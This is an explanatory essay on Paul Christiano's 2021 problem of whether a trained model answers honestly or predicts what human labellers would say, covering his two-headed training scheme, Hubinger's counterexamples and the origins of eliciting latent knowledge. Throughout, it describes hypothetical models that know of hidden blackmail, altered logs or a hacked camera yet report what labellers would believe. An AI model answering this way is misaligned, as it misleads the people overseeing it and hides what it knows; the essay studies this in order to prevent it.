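# Answering Honestly or Predicting Human Answers: Paul Christiano's 2021 Problem and How It Became Eliciting Latent Knowledge

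## Two ways for a trained model to answer questions

Developers often want to find out what a machine-learning model has learned about the world, and an obvious way is to train it to answer questions. They collect questions, have people write the answers, and adjust the model until its answers match. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend), asked how a very capable model trained this way would answer. It might report what it has learned about the world, or it might predict what people would have written. As long as people answered the training questions correctly, both methods fit the data. They give different answers only to questions that people would get wrong, which are the questions for which such a model would be most useful. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues restated the problem as "eliciting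 latent knowledge".

In Christiano's example, a model receives video from the last few days and answers questions in ordinary language about what will happen next, such as whether a woman named Alice will take the train home tonight. Developers give the model the video from time t₀ to time t₁ and ask human labellers what happened between t₁ and a later time t₂. They then train the model on the resulting triples of video, question and answer. Suppose the model becomes good enough at forecasting to predict, correctly, that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. How does it answer when somebody asks whether she is in trouble?

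The forecast is in the *world model*, the part of the system that represents what is happening and predicts what will happen. It is stored in whatever internal code training produced, so a further step has to turn it into English. An *intended model* translates what its world model represents into natural language. It would mention the blackmail. If the case were so borderline that people might disagree about whether to call it blackmail, it would at least discuss the case well enough for them to judge for themselves. An *instrumental model* has a similar world model, which includes the labellers, and answers by predicting what they would say. If the blackmailer is careful and the labellers would notice nothing, the instrumental model answers that Alice is fine, although its world model fully represents the threat.

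Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, wrote up work done with Christiano on the problem and put both models into a few lines of pseudocode, which makes it plain how little separates them. Each takes an input x (the video) and a question q. Each uses a world model W to turn x into a set of basic statements, and a deduction procedure D to derive further statements from those. Only the last step differs:

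M⁺(x, q) = f⁺(q, D(W(x)))

M⁻(x, q) = f⁻(q, D(W(x)))

In the intended model, f⁺ converts the question into a statement in the model's internal language, finds the answer among the deductions and converts it back into English. In the instrumental model, f⁻ searches the deductions for one of the form "the human answers a to question q" and outputs a. It treats q only as a string of characters to show a human and never interprets the question. When every label in the training data is correct, both models fit the data perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, so which one results depends on the biases of the training process.

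### Why imitation may be easier to learn

A common idealisation of those leanings is the *simplicity prior*, a preference for models with short descriptions. Under it, a model that takes k bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ before any data comes in. If a 20-bit model and a 23-bit model fit the data equally well, the shorter one is 2³ = 8 times as probable both before and after the data comes in. With no other candidates, their final probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. A gap of 100 bits gives odds of about 10³⁰ to one.

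Anything the two models share cancels out when their probabilities are compared. If both contain a world model of N bits, and their last steps take a and b bits, the ratio of their probabilities is 2^−(N+a) / 2^−(N+b) = 2^(b−a). However large N is, the ratio depends only on the last steps, which are a small part of each model. In Christiano's illustration, the models are about a trillion bits long, and a difference of some thousands of bits determines which is more probable.

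Christiano's main reason for expecting the instrumental model is that its version of that sliver seems simpler. A world model that can forecast Alice's week has to forecast people, and if it is good enough, it also covers the labellers and how their answers end up in a training set. The instrumental model therefore needs little more than a pointer to the part of the world model that represents what goes into the training set, which it then outputs. The intended model needs rules for turning the internal code into natural language. Written out naively, those rules have to include the meanings of the words, which is a great deal of information that does not compress. They partly repeat what the world model already contains, since one could infer what English means from the behaviour of the English speakers in it.

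Hubinger considers it very plausible, however, that the translation step could reuse information already in the world model. The argument depends on the length of f⁺ given the world model, and a world model with people in it may supply most of what f⁺ needs, so that neither question-answering model has an advantage. Hubinger then gives two cases in which the reuse fails. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, from which a dictionary would be hard to extract. Or it might represent people as reasoning in language, biases included. The shortest way to reuse their language would then also copy their mistakes, and the resulting translator would behave just like the instrumental model. This second case seems close to how any good model of people would represent them. The argument from simplicity is therefore a reason to worry, but not a proof. It also relies on an idealisation,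 the simplicity prior. When a commenter questioned one of the bit calculations, Christiano replied that he was not committed to that prior being a good one.

The other reason is that labels contain mistakes, and it hardly depends on description length. When the world model can predict a labeller's mistake, the instrumental model gives the same wrong answer and matches the label, while the intended model gives the right answer and doesn't match. These mismatches add up as more labels are collected, but any initial advantage of the intended model stays fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the intended model starts with an advantage of 10,000 bits, and that it gives each mistaken label a probability of 1/32 where the instrumental model is nearly certain of it. Each mistake then reduces the advantage by 5 bits, so 2,000 mistakes eliminate it. At one mistake per thousand labels, that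 takes two million labels. Christiano concludes that if developers keep collecting data and do nothing clever about the errors, training ends at the instrumental model however favourable the starting point was. Mistakes that the world model can't predict don't contribute to this, since the instrumental model fails to match those labels too.

### The naive training strategy and its optimists

The simplest response to mistaken labels is to leave out the questions that people get wrong. Christiano calls this the *naive training strategy*. Developers train one system both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer a wide range of questions about the world. They train the answers using only questions that humans can reliably answer. They want the system to share whatever knowledge helps it do the task, not to justify its decisions. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a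 merger, it should mention the merger, and if it expects the merger because the executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks too.

Choosing questions carefully removes much of the push that bad labels give towards the instrumental model, but it doesn't make translation any easier. Also, the more strictly developers keep to questions with reliable answers, the more their data consists of cases where the intended and instrumental models agree. The strategy then depends on the hope that a model will naturally learn to answer honestly from such data and will keep doing so on questions no human could have answered.

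Many people hold that hope. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised Christiano's posts, explains the intuition that "answer as well as you can" feels like a much simpler rule than "work out what a human would say, and say that". The audio edition, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #158* (2021), came out on 29 July under the question of whether to be optimistic about generalisation. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists about alignment were counting on something like this. At the other extreme, many alignment researchers doubted the entire project. Christiano disagreed with them mostly about method, since he wanted to find the simplest case in which a problem is hard before concluding that it is hard.

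The optimists' case is stronger for some kinds of output than for others. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed testing the hope on existing language models. In the comments, Christiano argued that a mapping from internal symbols to natural-language expressions is more likely to generalise than good decisions are, because the intended way of translating one world model into another is the same for every question, while decisions have no comparable uniformity. He also suggested checking answers that nobody can verify for plausibility and coherence. Each check rules out some bad ways of answering, and eventually telling the truth might be the easiest remaining way to pass them all. A sceptic in the thread put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent, noting that the training data is consistent with complete honesty, with coherent but often inaccurate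 answers, and with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under enough questioning requires a working understanding of what the words mean to people. That may be right, but an instrumental model also contains such an understanding, in its model of the labellers, so coherence by itself is not evidence against imitation.

The newsletter describes another way the strategy could fail. A system might translate its knowledge into human concepts or observations early on and reason from those, so its answer would miss anything the human concepts leave out. Shah compares this to a robot hand that looked to its human judges as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

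### Earlier versions of the worry

The problem predates the 2021 posts. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 3 June 2020) begins with a model that predicts what Alice will say next. People can check these predictions against what she says. The model may also contain a detailed representation of what she is thinking, which people cannot check. Christiano called information accessible if people can verify it themselves, or if the simplest model that supplies verifiable information also supplies it. He called the rest inaccessible. For example, what appears on a computer screen is accessible, but whether someone has compromised the computer may not be.

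The instrumental model had already appeared in a more general form. Whatever score developers use to grade answers, a model could follow a policy of giving the answer that will score best, and it would give good answers only because they happen to score well. Imitating human labellers is the special case in which the score is agreement with their labels, so a cleverer grading scheme alone does not remove the problem. Christiano did find that honesty would take slightly less computation, because the strategic policy has to work out what is true and then what to say, while an honest one can stop after the first step. He saw no clear way to use this advantage, because developers who chose the model that needed the least computation over the simplest one would give up too much capability.

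One proposed remedy was *imitative generalisation*, which uses machine learning only to model the world. It relies on human judgement about which translations into human concepts are plausible, rather than on whichever translation a network would learn most easily. Christiano still expected this to be part of a solution, but in 2021 he set it aside to study networks that do the modelling and translating together, and to ask whether changing what training favours would be enough to solve the problem in them.

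### What counts as an honest answer

Some readers doubted the distinction between the two models. One commenter on Christiano's post saw no way to tell "real" answers from others and, on philosophical grounds, did not expect one to exist. The commenter argued that answers are more or less useful for some purpose, and that the purposes are human, so the intended model also imitates human answers, just less directly.

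Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. He thought it could still be distinguished from predicting human answers, because everyone agrees that humans can be mistaken or manipulated, and imitating a manipulated human is clearly not answering honestly. In his example, a model reports that no one entered the datacenter, when in fact someone went in, took control of the drives that held the surveillance logs, and altered the logs to remove every trace of the visit. We can recognize that this answer is wrong without a theory of truth, and we can ask what in the training led to it. Christiano considered two things fundamental: training algorithms, which are programs one can run, and stories about how those algorithms lead to bad outcomes, which are predictions. He treated terms like "honest" as aids for finding such stories.

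The commenter then posed a harder variant, in which the person who went in was authorised and the question came up during an inquiry into a security breach. "No one entered" might then be a reasonable answer. This is a fair point about categories, and it means that fixing imitation would not settle every question of what to report, but it doesn't affect the case of the altered logs. Another reader suggested taking "honestly" to mean "appropriately, to the best of your knowledge", which assumes nothing about true categories. For some questions, such as whether a picture is good art, the best available answer may be a prediction of how a particular person would respond, so even an intended model would need a model of people. Christiano's problem requires only that there be some questions on which people can be plainly wrong, such as those involving hidden blackmail or doctored logs.

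An objection about wording causes more trouble in practice. An open question can be answered honestly in many ways, but a system trained to match human text has to produce the particular answer the labeller wrote, which takes a good model of how the labeller thinks. Suppose the intended model assigns equal probability to ten equally honest phrasings, while the instrumental model can predict which one the labeller will choose. The intended model then scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, worse on every question, even though no labeller has made a mistake. Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever before honest answering could even be the best-scoring policy. He suggested that, instead of imitating text, the model learn comparisons between pairs of answers and be corrected only when one answer is unambiguously worse. It would then never be penalised for choosing one honest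 phrasing over another. He thought this approach still had many problems and was unsure whether they were soluble.

Developers could also start with yes-or-no questions. An honest model and a labeller who knows the facts then have to agree exactly, because their answers can't differ in wording. But a yes-or-no question has to name its subject, so someone has to think of blackmail before they can ask whether anyone is blackmailing Alice.

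## The two-headed training scheme

Christiano's 2021 proposal has three steps intended to change what training favours. He hoped step 1 would cancel the advantage that the instrumental model gets from needing no translation rules, step 2 would give the intended model a small advantage, and step 3 would stop mistaken labels from eliminating that small advantage.

The instrumental model gets its language from the people in its world model. In step 1, Christiano wanted to reverse this by specifying the language first, then using it to narrow down how the model represents people. Few possible representations have people using words correctly across a wide range of questions, so a model that already has the translation rules needs fewer bits to pick out the right representation.

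### Drawing a model in two stages

The saving depends on the order in which the parts of the model are chosen. Adam Scherlis, who found the algorithm confusing and wrote an explanation for anyone else in the same position, began with a version that involves no machine learning. Suppose a candidate solution has two parts, a and b, and a prior gives each pair a probability p(a, b). Let G be a test that a pair either passes or fails. Draw a first. Then keep that a and draw b over and over until the pair passes. A passing pair comes out with probability

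p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

where p(G | a) is the chance that a random b passes together with that a. The failed draws lose their probability, and all of it goes to passing pairs with the same a. The harder an a is to satisfy, the more its few passing partners gain.

Suppose the wanted pair has probability 0.01 and its *a* passes the test with probability 0.1, while an unwanted pair has probability 0.04 and its *a* passes with probability 0.9. Before the test, the unwanted pair is four times as likely. Afterwards, the wanted pair has a relative weight of 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 and the unwanted pair 0.04/0.9 ≈ 0.044, so the wanted pair is more than twice as likely. This works only because *a* stays fixed while *b* varies. If the whole pair were discarded and redrawn after each failure, the probability of every passing pair would grow by the same factor and the odds would still be four to one.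 A reader of Scherlis's explanation compared the effect to doors. Almost anyone can push open a plain door, but if a complicated lock opens, you can infer a lot about the key.

Scherlis also used the procedure to find the second-simplest solution to a problem. Let a consist of two rules that both use the same b, and let G require the rules to give the same results. The simplest choice is to use the simplest rule twice, but two copies agree whatever b is, so that choice gains nothing from the test. Two rules that really differ agree only for unusual values of b, so they gain a lot. The procedure can therefore find the second-simplest rule along with the simplest, although it doesn't show which is which. Scherlis suggested trying this on image recognition, to find the second-simplest way to recognise a dog. In Christiano's problem, the simplest rule is to predict the labellers, and he hoped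 that the second would be honest translation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later described a penalty based on a similar idea.

### The bit account

Christiano's network has one world model and two *heads*. A head is a final part of a network that turns shared internal computation into one kind of output, here an answer. The intended head answers as the intended model does, and the instrumental head answers as the instrumental model does. The first stage draws both heads and part of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage repeatedly draws the rest, including those facts, until the network meets the *agreement condition*, which requires both heads to give the same answers on a chosen set of questions. Developers choose questions they believe people have answered correctly.

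In Christiano's example, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the intended head takes 10,000 and the instrumental head takes 1,000. An ordinary simplicity prior favors the instrumental model, which takes N + 1,000 bits, over the intended model, which takes N + 10,000. In the two-stage scheme, the first stage specifies half the world model and both heads, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would add N/2 bits, and the total of N + 11,000 would be worse than for either model alone. But if only one in 2ᵏ ways of completing the world model makes the heads agree, the condition saves k bits. With k = 10,000, the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits and the total is N + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental model.

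The figure of 10,000 depends on Christiano's assumption that the people in a randomly completed world model use language correctly as rarely as a head drawn at random from the simplicity prior. For the head, that probability is 2^−10,000, because correct usage takes 10,000 bits to specify. If the probability for the people were 2^−6,000, the total would be N + 5,000 and the instrumental model would be 4,000 bits ahead. As an extreme case, he imagined a world model that follows physics from the big bang until language users evolve and take over. Such a model would probably produce correct usage far more often than random rules would. He thought such cases would not be a problem once developers combined the scheme with iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems, but he left that argument out.

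One commenter calculated a saving of only 9,000 bits, the difference between the numbers of bits needed to specify the two heads. The total would then be N + 2,000, and the instrumental model would still need 1,000 fewer bits. The commenter had taken the 9,000-bit difference as a measure of how rare truthful people are in the world model. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits measure how rare it is for a function to look up what a human says, not how often humans answer correctly. He added that even an honest person's answer differs from the model's honest answer whenever the person is mistaken. His reply is sound if one accepts his assumption, but the assumption is a guess about a quantity that nobody has measured.

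Christiano also expected to recover at most the bits spent on the intended head, because the second stage could make the heads agree by turning the instrumental head into a copy of the intended one. Even if developers prevented changes to the heads, training could probably build the same copy inside the world model. Step 1 can therefore at most put honesty on equal terms with the alternative. It also treats the two heads symmetrically, so it doesn't determine which one developers should listen to.

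A model could in principle get the same saving under an ordinary simplicity prior by storing only the first stage and an instruction to complete the world model so that the heads agree. But it would then have to solve a very hard search problem every time it answered a question. Christiano's scheme moves that search into training, where he hoped an efficient algorithm could handle it.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* restates step 1 more precisely. A first group of parameters, θ₁, contains both heads and a world model with a human-sized hole in it. A second group, θ₂, fills the hole. The intended model is as simple as the unintended one if the agreement condition saves as many bits in describing the people in the hole as the translation step f⁺ adds. This calculation also assumes that specifying which parts of the model belong to which group takes no bits.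 Hubinger called that assumption "quite suspect" and had no satisfactory answer if it fails.

A reader of this version doubted that the condition would do anything useful. If both heads have to compute the same function, then drawing them until they match is the same as drawing one head twice, which squares the head's prior probability and only strengthens the existing preference for simple heads. Hubinger answered that the heads remain different functions of what the world model deduces. They give the same answers only once the second stage has put accurate enough models of people into the hole, and only on questions the modeled people understand, so the condition constrains those models. The reader accepted this explanation of how the condition works but still didn't see why the scheme should save at least as much complexity as it adds.

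### A loss function for neural networks

A neural network has real-valued parameters, so Christiano replaced description length with distance. Training starts from initial parameters θ₀ and changes them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long series of small steps that each reduce the error. He treated this as roughly equivalent to fitting the data with a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀. Let L(θ) be the log probability that the first head gives to the correct answers, and C(θ) the average difference between the two heads' answers on the training set. The scheme draws θ₁ from a bell-shaped distribution around θ₀. It then draws θ₂ from one around θ₁, with a penalty λC(θ₂) for disagreement, where λ is a large number. Here θ₁ and θ₂ are successive settings of the whole network, not the separate groups in Hubinger's version. Up to a constant, the log probability of the pair after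 seeing the data is

L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−|θ′ − θ₁|² − λC(θ′)) dθ′

The first term rewards fitting the labels. The two squared distances penalize moving from θ₀ to θ₁ and from there to θ₂, and the fourth term enforces the agreement condition. The last term subtracts the logarithm of an integral, which adds up the prior weight of every setting θ′ that the second stage could have drawn, counting settings where the heads disagree much less. If few of those settings make the heads agree, the integral is small and its logarithm is very negative, so subtracting it raises the total, offsetting the penalty for moving. This corresponds to dividing by p(G | a) in Scherlis's formula. Without the last term, the best θ₁ would lie halfway between θ₀ and θ₂.

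That integral is also the hard part to compute, since each change to θ₁ seems to require a new search over θ′. Christiano pointed to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a discriminator learns to tell its output from real data. The best discriminator changes slowly as the generator changes, so developers don't retrain it from scratch each time. If the best θ′ also changes slowly with θ₁, training can similarly alternate between updating θ₂ by ordinary SGD and adjusting θ₁ so that the latest update to θ₂ reduces disagreement as much as possible.

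SGD could reduce disagreement between the heads by making the modelled world so simple that every question has a simple answer. To prevent this, Christiano would also add a stop-gradient, which treats the intended head as fixed when differentiating C. The gradient of C would then reach the network only through the instrumental head. A commenter asked why this was necessary, since fitting the labels already requires a detailed world model. Christiano thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with the stop-gradient, but he was very uneasy about it because it makes the algorithm harder to reason about as a whole and he knew of no equivalent for a search over programs. Hubinger's version omits the stop-gradient.

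Squared distance also doesn't suit the argument very well. Moving a parameter by a distance d incurs a penalty of d² if one stage makes the whole move, but only d²/2 if each stage makes half of it. The formula therefore favors splitting every change between the stages, while the bit account requires the heads to be specified in one stage and the people in the other. A penalty on absolute distance would be d however the stages divided the move. Christiano made this point himself in the comments and said he did not particularly believe this formulation would work.

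### A second labelling process

Even if step 1 works perfectly, many models fit the data and have about the same prior probability. Step 2 adds a second way of producing labels. In the *simple* process, a person on the scene answers the question. In the *complex* process, developers collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then do their best to work out what happened, possibly with help from AI systems. They can also have a model generate hypothetical situations, such as ones where the simple process would go wrong, and label those.

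The developers then make two datasets. The small one contains questions on which they believe the simple process is right. The large one contains these plus perhaps a tenth as many on which the simple process is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake. The small dataset defines the agreement condition, and the first head has to fit the large one.

Shah's newsletter explains the idea with a cruder algorithm. Developers train a model on the simple process's correct answers, test it on harder questions where the two processes disagree, and start again from scratch whenever it fails. This rules out a model that predicts the simple process, but one that predicts the complex process will pass, and developers can't add examples of mistakes that their best process misses. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based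 training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

Christiano relied on the prior to determine the outcome. He supposed that a head predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits to specify, one predicting the complex process 2,000, and the intended head 10,000. Each of the network's two heads could be any of these three, which gives nine pairs. In the table, s is the number of bits that agreement between a complex and a simple head would save.

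| First head | Second head | Cost of both heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | s | at least N + 2,000 − s |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
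| Simple | Any | – | – | Fails on the large dataset |

Two identical heads take no more bits to specify than one, but they agree automatically, so their agreement saves no bits. The pair with an intended first head and a simple second head needs 1,000 fewer bits than the pairs at N + 2,000. It also needs fewer than the complex-simple pair as long as s is below 1,000, meaning that the complex and simple heads agree on the small dataset in more than one in 2^1,000 random world models. Christiano found this plausible because under normal conditions the complex process mostly reaches the same answer as the simple one. Knowing what counts as an error takes some information about people, but little compared with a whole language.

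Christiano called the full set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic". The small dataset has to be rich enough for agreement to recover all 10,000 bits needed to specify the intended head. If agreement recovered only 9,000, the wanted pair would take N + 2,000 bits and tie with a network that predicts the complex process twice. If it recovered fewer, the wanted pair would lose.

The complex process also has to be harder to predict than the simple one. Christiano's best hope for achieving this was to have AI systems help with the labelling. A model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself, so it would need some trick, such as working out the equilibrium of a game between several such models. He worried most that predicting the simple process efficiently might need equally complicated tricks, which would eliminate the 1,000-bit gap. The total for the complex-intended pair similarly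 depends on the complex head remaining harder to specify than the simple one even when the intended head is already available.

### Coping with label errors

Steps 1 and 2 both assume that the intended model agrees with every label, since enough predictable mistakes in the labels would outweigh any prior. Perfect labels seem impossible, so Christiano aimed for labels with no errors the model can identify.

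In his example, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. People who later study the video don't see it either, so the complex process confirms the wrong number. If the model hasn't inferred that the chair is there, the wrong label does no harm, because the intended model gives the same number. The label favours the instrumental model only when the model has inferred both that the chair is there and why people missed it.

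To reduce such cases, developers would train on comparisons between the model's answers instead of on human-written text, and keep only the comparisons they are confident about. Missing a chair then matters only if it leads developers to confidently reject a good answer. Comparisons also help with step 2, which requires the labels from the simple and complex processes to match exactly, since an instrumental model could exploit any difference in wording. But developers might still need to train the model to imitate text early on to keep the system competitive, and they would have to adapt the whole scheme to that.

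The model could also help by answering questions about the developers' own mistakes. If it answers a wide enough range of questions, they can ask why they might have got one wrong, and it can tell them about the chair behind the cabinet. The explanation only has to be plausible enough that they no longer confidently reject the answer. A model could therefore make up elaborate stories about human error without being penalised, as long as they are plausible. Christiano argued that the procedure doesn't reward such stories either, so the prior still favours the intended model if steps 1 and 2 succeed. This requires the dataset to stay rich after developers have dropped every unclear comparison, since otherwise a model that makes up stories might be much shorter than the intended one.

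Developers can also avoid collecting data where strong adversaries are trying to mislead them. Many alignment proposals become circular here, because they need the AI to protect people from manipulation but work only if the AI predicts that no manipulation will occur. This scheme only requires developers to know that nobody corrupted the data they have already trained on. Christiano also wanted ways to make labelling more reliable and more secure against attack, though he described these as hopes rather than algorithms. He was fairly optimistic about label errors, which seemed to him closer to a traditional machine-learning problem. He had spent little time on them because he was more worried that training would fail even with perfect data.

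*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* sets a more limited target for these techniques. They might produce the answers of an idealised human who draws exactly the right conclusions from the observations, rather than those of a real person, who only approximates these conclusions. The idealised human could still be wrong about events that leave no trace in the observations.

Christiano presented the scheme as work in progress. He thought almost all of the specifics were relatively unlikely to hold up in the long term, though he felt he had learned something about each step. He didn't know whether the problem was one of the core difficulties of alignment or a relatively unimportant special case. He planned to look next for failures that none of the three steps could fix.

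## Counterexamples to the scheme

Hubinger and Christiano looked for failures in step 1 and found several. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* presents the search as a contest between a defender and an attacker, covering only models that fit every label. The defender proposes a prior and a way of building the intended model that should make it at least as probable as the instrumental model. The attacker then looks for a model that answers in some unintended way and is more probable than the intended one, and may make any reasonable assumptions to find it. The intended model only has to be as probable as the alternatives, because Christiano never expected step 1 to do more than remove a disadvantage.

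The defender's first proposal is an ordinary simplicity prior with no second stage. Hubinger thought this might well give a tie already, but assumed it doesn't so that the analysis could continue. The attacks therefore test whether the two-headed scheme would work if developers needed it, and leave open whether they do.

### Any condition for the price of describing it

In the scheme, the second stage redraws its share of the parameters until the two heads agree. Hubinger noticed that this use of two heads amounts to a single yes-or-no test, so they can be replaced by an output head, which gives the answers, and a *check head, which has to output "yes" on every training input*. The parameters drawn in the first stage determine what the check head tests, which could be whether the intended and instrumental answers match, but could just as well be something else. A model can therefore impose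 any condition on its second-stage parameters using only the bits needed to describe that condition.

If a condition takes c bits to describe and one in 2ᵏ random completions of the network satisfies it, the model gains k − c bits, so a condition helps only if it is short to describe and hard to satisfy. A commenter asked why the check head wouldn't always output "yes", which takes almost no bits to describe. Hubinger replied that it could, but then every completion would pass, k would be zero, and the result would be the ordinary instrumental model.

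Christiano had hoped that agreement between the heads would be such a condition and would offset the complexity of the translation rules f⁺. But an attacker can get the same kind of offset for an unintended model by keeping the instrumental way of answering and adding a different condition that is short and hard to satisfy. The resulting model can be simpler overall than the intended one.

### Leaking the dataset into the prior

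Suppose a good enough world model can predict one part of each training input from the rest, such as the second half of a video from the first. The attacker leaves the whole world model to the second stage. The check head tests whether that world model predicts the second half of each training video with certainty, given the first half. This test is short, but only a world model that represents the filmed events in great detail can pass it. Most of the world model may therefore not count toward the complexity of the attacker's model, which still answers questions by looking up what a human would say.

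The defender can apply the same prediction test to the intended model, in addition to the agreement condition. Both models then need few bits to specify their world models, and the comparison depends on how many more bits agreement saves. It probably saves very few, because a world model that predicts the data in this much detail is likely to contain all of natural language already. The translation rules, however, belong to the first stage, so the intended model has to specify them in full before the test has fixed anything. In Christiano's example, they take 10,000 bits. If the prediction test already fixes 9,900 of the bits that agreement would have saved, agreement saves only 100 more, and the intended model needs 9,900 more bits than the other model.

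Hubinger called this problem *dataset conditioning* and thought it was probably the most fatal one for Christiano's version of the scheme. Because the scheme checks its condition on the training inputs, it leaks information about those inputs into the prior, and a bad model can use that information to specify its world model in fewer bits.

### Rocks for brains

The repair is to check the condition on all possible inputs and only then use the dataset to fit the labels. Nobody can list all possible inputs, so Hubinger hoped for a setup like a GAN, in which an adversary searches for inputs that violate the condition. The adversary's task is harder because the test can apply only to realistic inputs, since no world model can predict the second half of a video of random noise. The model therefore has to include a description of which inputs are realistic. Hubinger expected this description to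 be about as long as the world model itself, because a world model's job is already to predict what will show up in the world.

There may be a simple substitute, though. Suppose the dataset contains a cryptographic public key and some documents signed with it. The attacker can require prediction only for inputs with a valid signature, which is easy to check. An adversary with access to the dataset can present the signed documents but can't sign new ones. The world model then has to predict the people who wrote the signed documents, and the saving overlaps with the saving from agreement as before. Hubinger proposed never letting the adversary see the dataset, although that might make the scheme impossible to implement in machine learning.

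Checking all inputs also creates a difficulty for the defender. A commenter who knows no German asked what the model should do with a question about the meaning of a German phrase. If the heads had to agree everywhere, the model would have to answer "I don't know". The intended model therefore requires agreement only on questions that pass a test, U, of whether the modelled human should be able to understand and answer them correctly. The check head outputs "yes" whenever U fails or the two answers match. U has to concern what the human *should* understand. Testing whether the human *does* understand would be essentially the same as testing whether the answers match, so the check would require a match only where one already exists and would exclude nothing.

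If s is the number of bits the condition saves, the intended model ties with the instrumental model only if

s ≥ length(f⁺) + length(U)

The attack that Hubinger named *rocks for brains* makes s almost zero. U depends on the model of the human, which the second stage draws. If that human understands nothing, U fails for every question, so the heads never have to agree and the condition holds vacuously. Such a network would get the labelled questions about people wrong, so it couldn't win the contest itself, but it shows that the condition is easy to satisfy. If a human with a rock for a brain takes 50 bits to describe, at least one completion in 2⁵⁰ passes, so the condition saves at most 50 bits, while f⁺ alone takes 10,000.

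Hubinger's other calculations treat the bits saved as equal to the length of the shortest completion that passes. This is an approximation, which Christiano conjectured is off by at most a constant factor. The rocks-for-brains argument needs only an upper limit on the saving, and that limit is guaranteed. Hubinger also described a variant that does fit the labels, in which the network models people well enough to answer questions about them, but the modelled people understand nothing about any other subject. This saves the bits needed to describe their general beliefs.

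Hubinger thought this attack was as fatal to the repaired scheme as dataset conditioning was to the original. The suggested fix is to replace U with a fixed category of questions, such as those about basic facts, that doesn't depend on the model of the human. Hubinger thought such a category wouldn't be very hard to specify, but expected a full test of understanding built without the human model to be long enough to cancel the savings. The category would have to be narrow enough to describe briefly and broad enough for agreement on it to determine how people use language, and Hubinger didn't supply one.

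### Other attacks and a doubt about open questions

The overlap that defeats the intended model in dataset conditioning also occurs with weaker conditions, such as requiring the world model to be logically consistent. Hubinger called the general case the *composition problem*. Drawing the parameters in many rounds might help, because the translation rules could then come after the consistency check and benefit from it, but Hubinger hadn't worked this out and expected it to be very hard to implement.

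*Bit-splitting* concerns the assumption that it takes no bits to specify how the model is divided between the two stages. Letting the network grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, might remove the problem. Hubinger also doubted that real networks have the kind of prior that causes it.

In *event avoidance*, the second stage draws people who never get into some complicated situation, such as choosing to live for a million years, so the network doesn't have to model what they would do in it. The stop-gradient that Christiano proposed in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* should reduce the incentive to do this. Hubinger found an equivalent of the stop-gradient for a search over programs, but it gives the intended model only a factor-of-two advantage and involves drawing models uniformly at random, which is probably impossible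 with neural networks.

A commenter raised a different doubt, that a dataset restricted to answers that are certainly correct might not recover all 10,000 bits. Developers can be very confident about how many chairs are in a room, but much less confident about the best answer to "How should I go about designing a chair?" Agreement on factual questions might determine how each internal statement translates into a sentence, but answering an open question also requires choosing which true statements to report, and that choice depends on what the person asking values. Hubinger expected a model that had learned to answer factual questions in the intended way to generalise to open ones. Christiano thought that once developers could find out what the model believed about closed questions, they could handle the choice separately, for instance by having AI systems debate which answer is better. He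 was more worried about other problems, which he thought very likely to "sink this entire family of approaches".

### When the AI and the human model the world differently

In Christiano's original argument, the instrumental model has an advantage because the network already needs a model of people and can reuse it. His own counterexample works even if the network has no other reason to model people. In it, the AI and the human may describe the world in different terms. For example, the human might think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents small parts that can move between objects, or the human might treat "tree" as a basic category while the AI classifies plants in some other way.

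Let s be a possible history of the world in the human's terms. The human gives each history a probability P(s), and O(s) is what the cameras would show if s were true. An idealised human who sees the observations ω works out which histories could have produced them and reads the answer to a question q off the resulting probabilities:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has its own histories s′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′. To answer in the human's terms it needs a map c, which takes each of its histories to the matching human one, for example by grouping parts into objects. The intended procedure is to draw conclusions in the AI's terms first and translate them afterwards:

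IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

A model that uses HumanAnswer also translates from AI histories to human ones, but indirectly. It takes what the AI expects the cameras to show and computes what a human would infer from that. Christiano wrote this map as c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The two maps give different results when someone hacks a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The AI's world model represents both the hack and the empty room. The intended map c takes this history to the human history in which someone has hacked the camera. The indirect map keeps only the video, which looks the same as a video of a real cat. Suppose the human's prior probability is 0.1 for a real cat and one in a million for a hack that produces this video. After seeing the video, the human is about 99.999 per cent sure that there is a cat, and HumanAnswer gives the same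 probability, even though the AI's model represents the room as empty. Removing careless errors from the labels wouldn't help, because this idealised human makes none.

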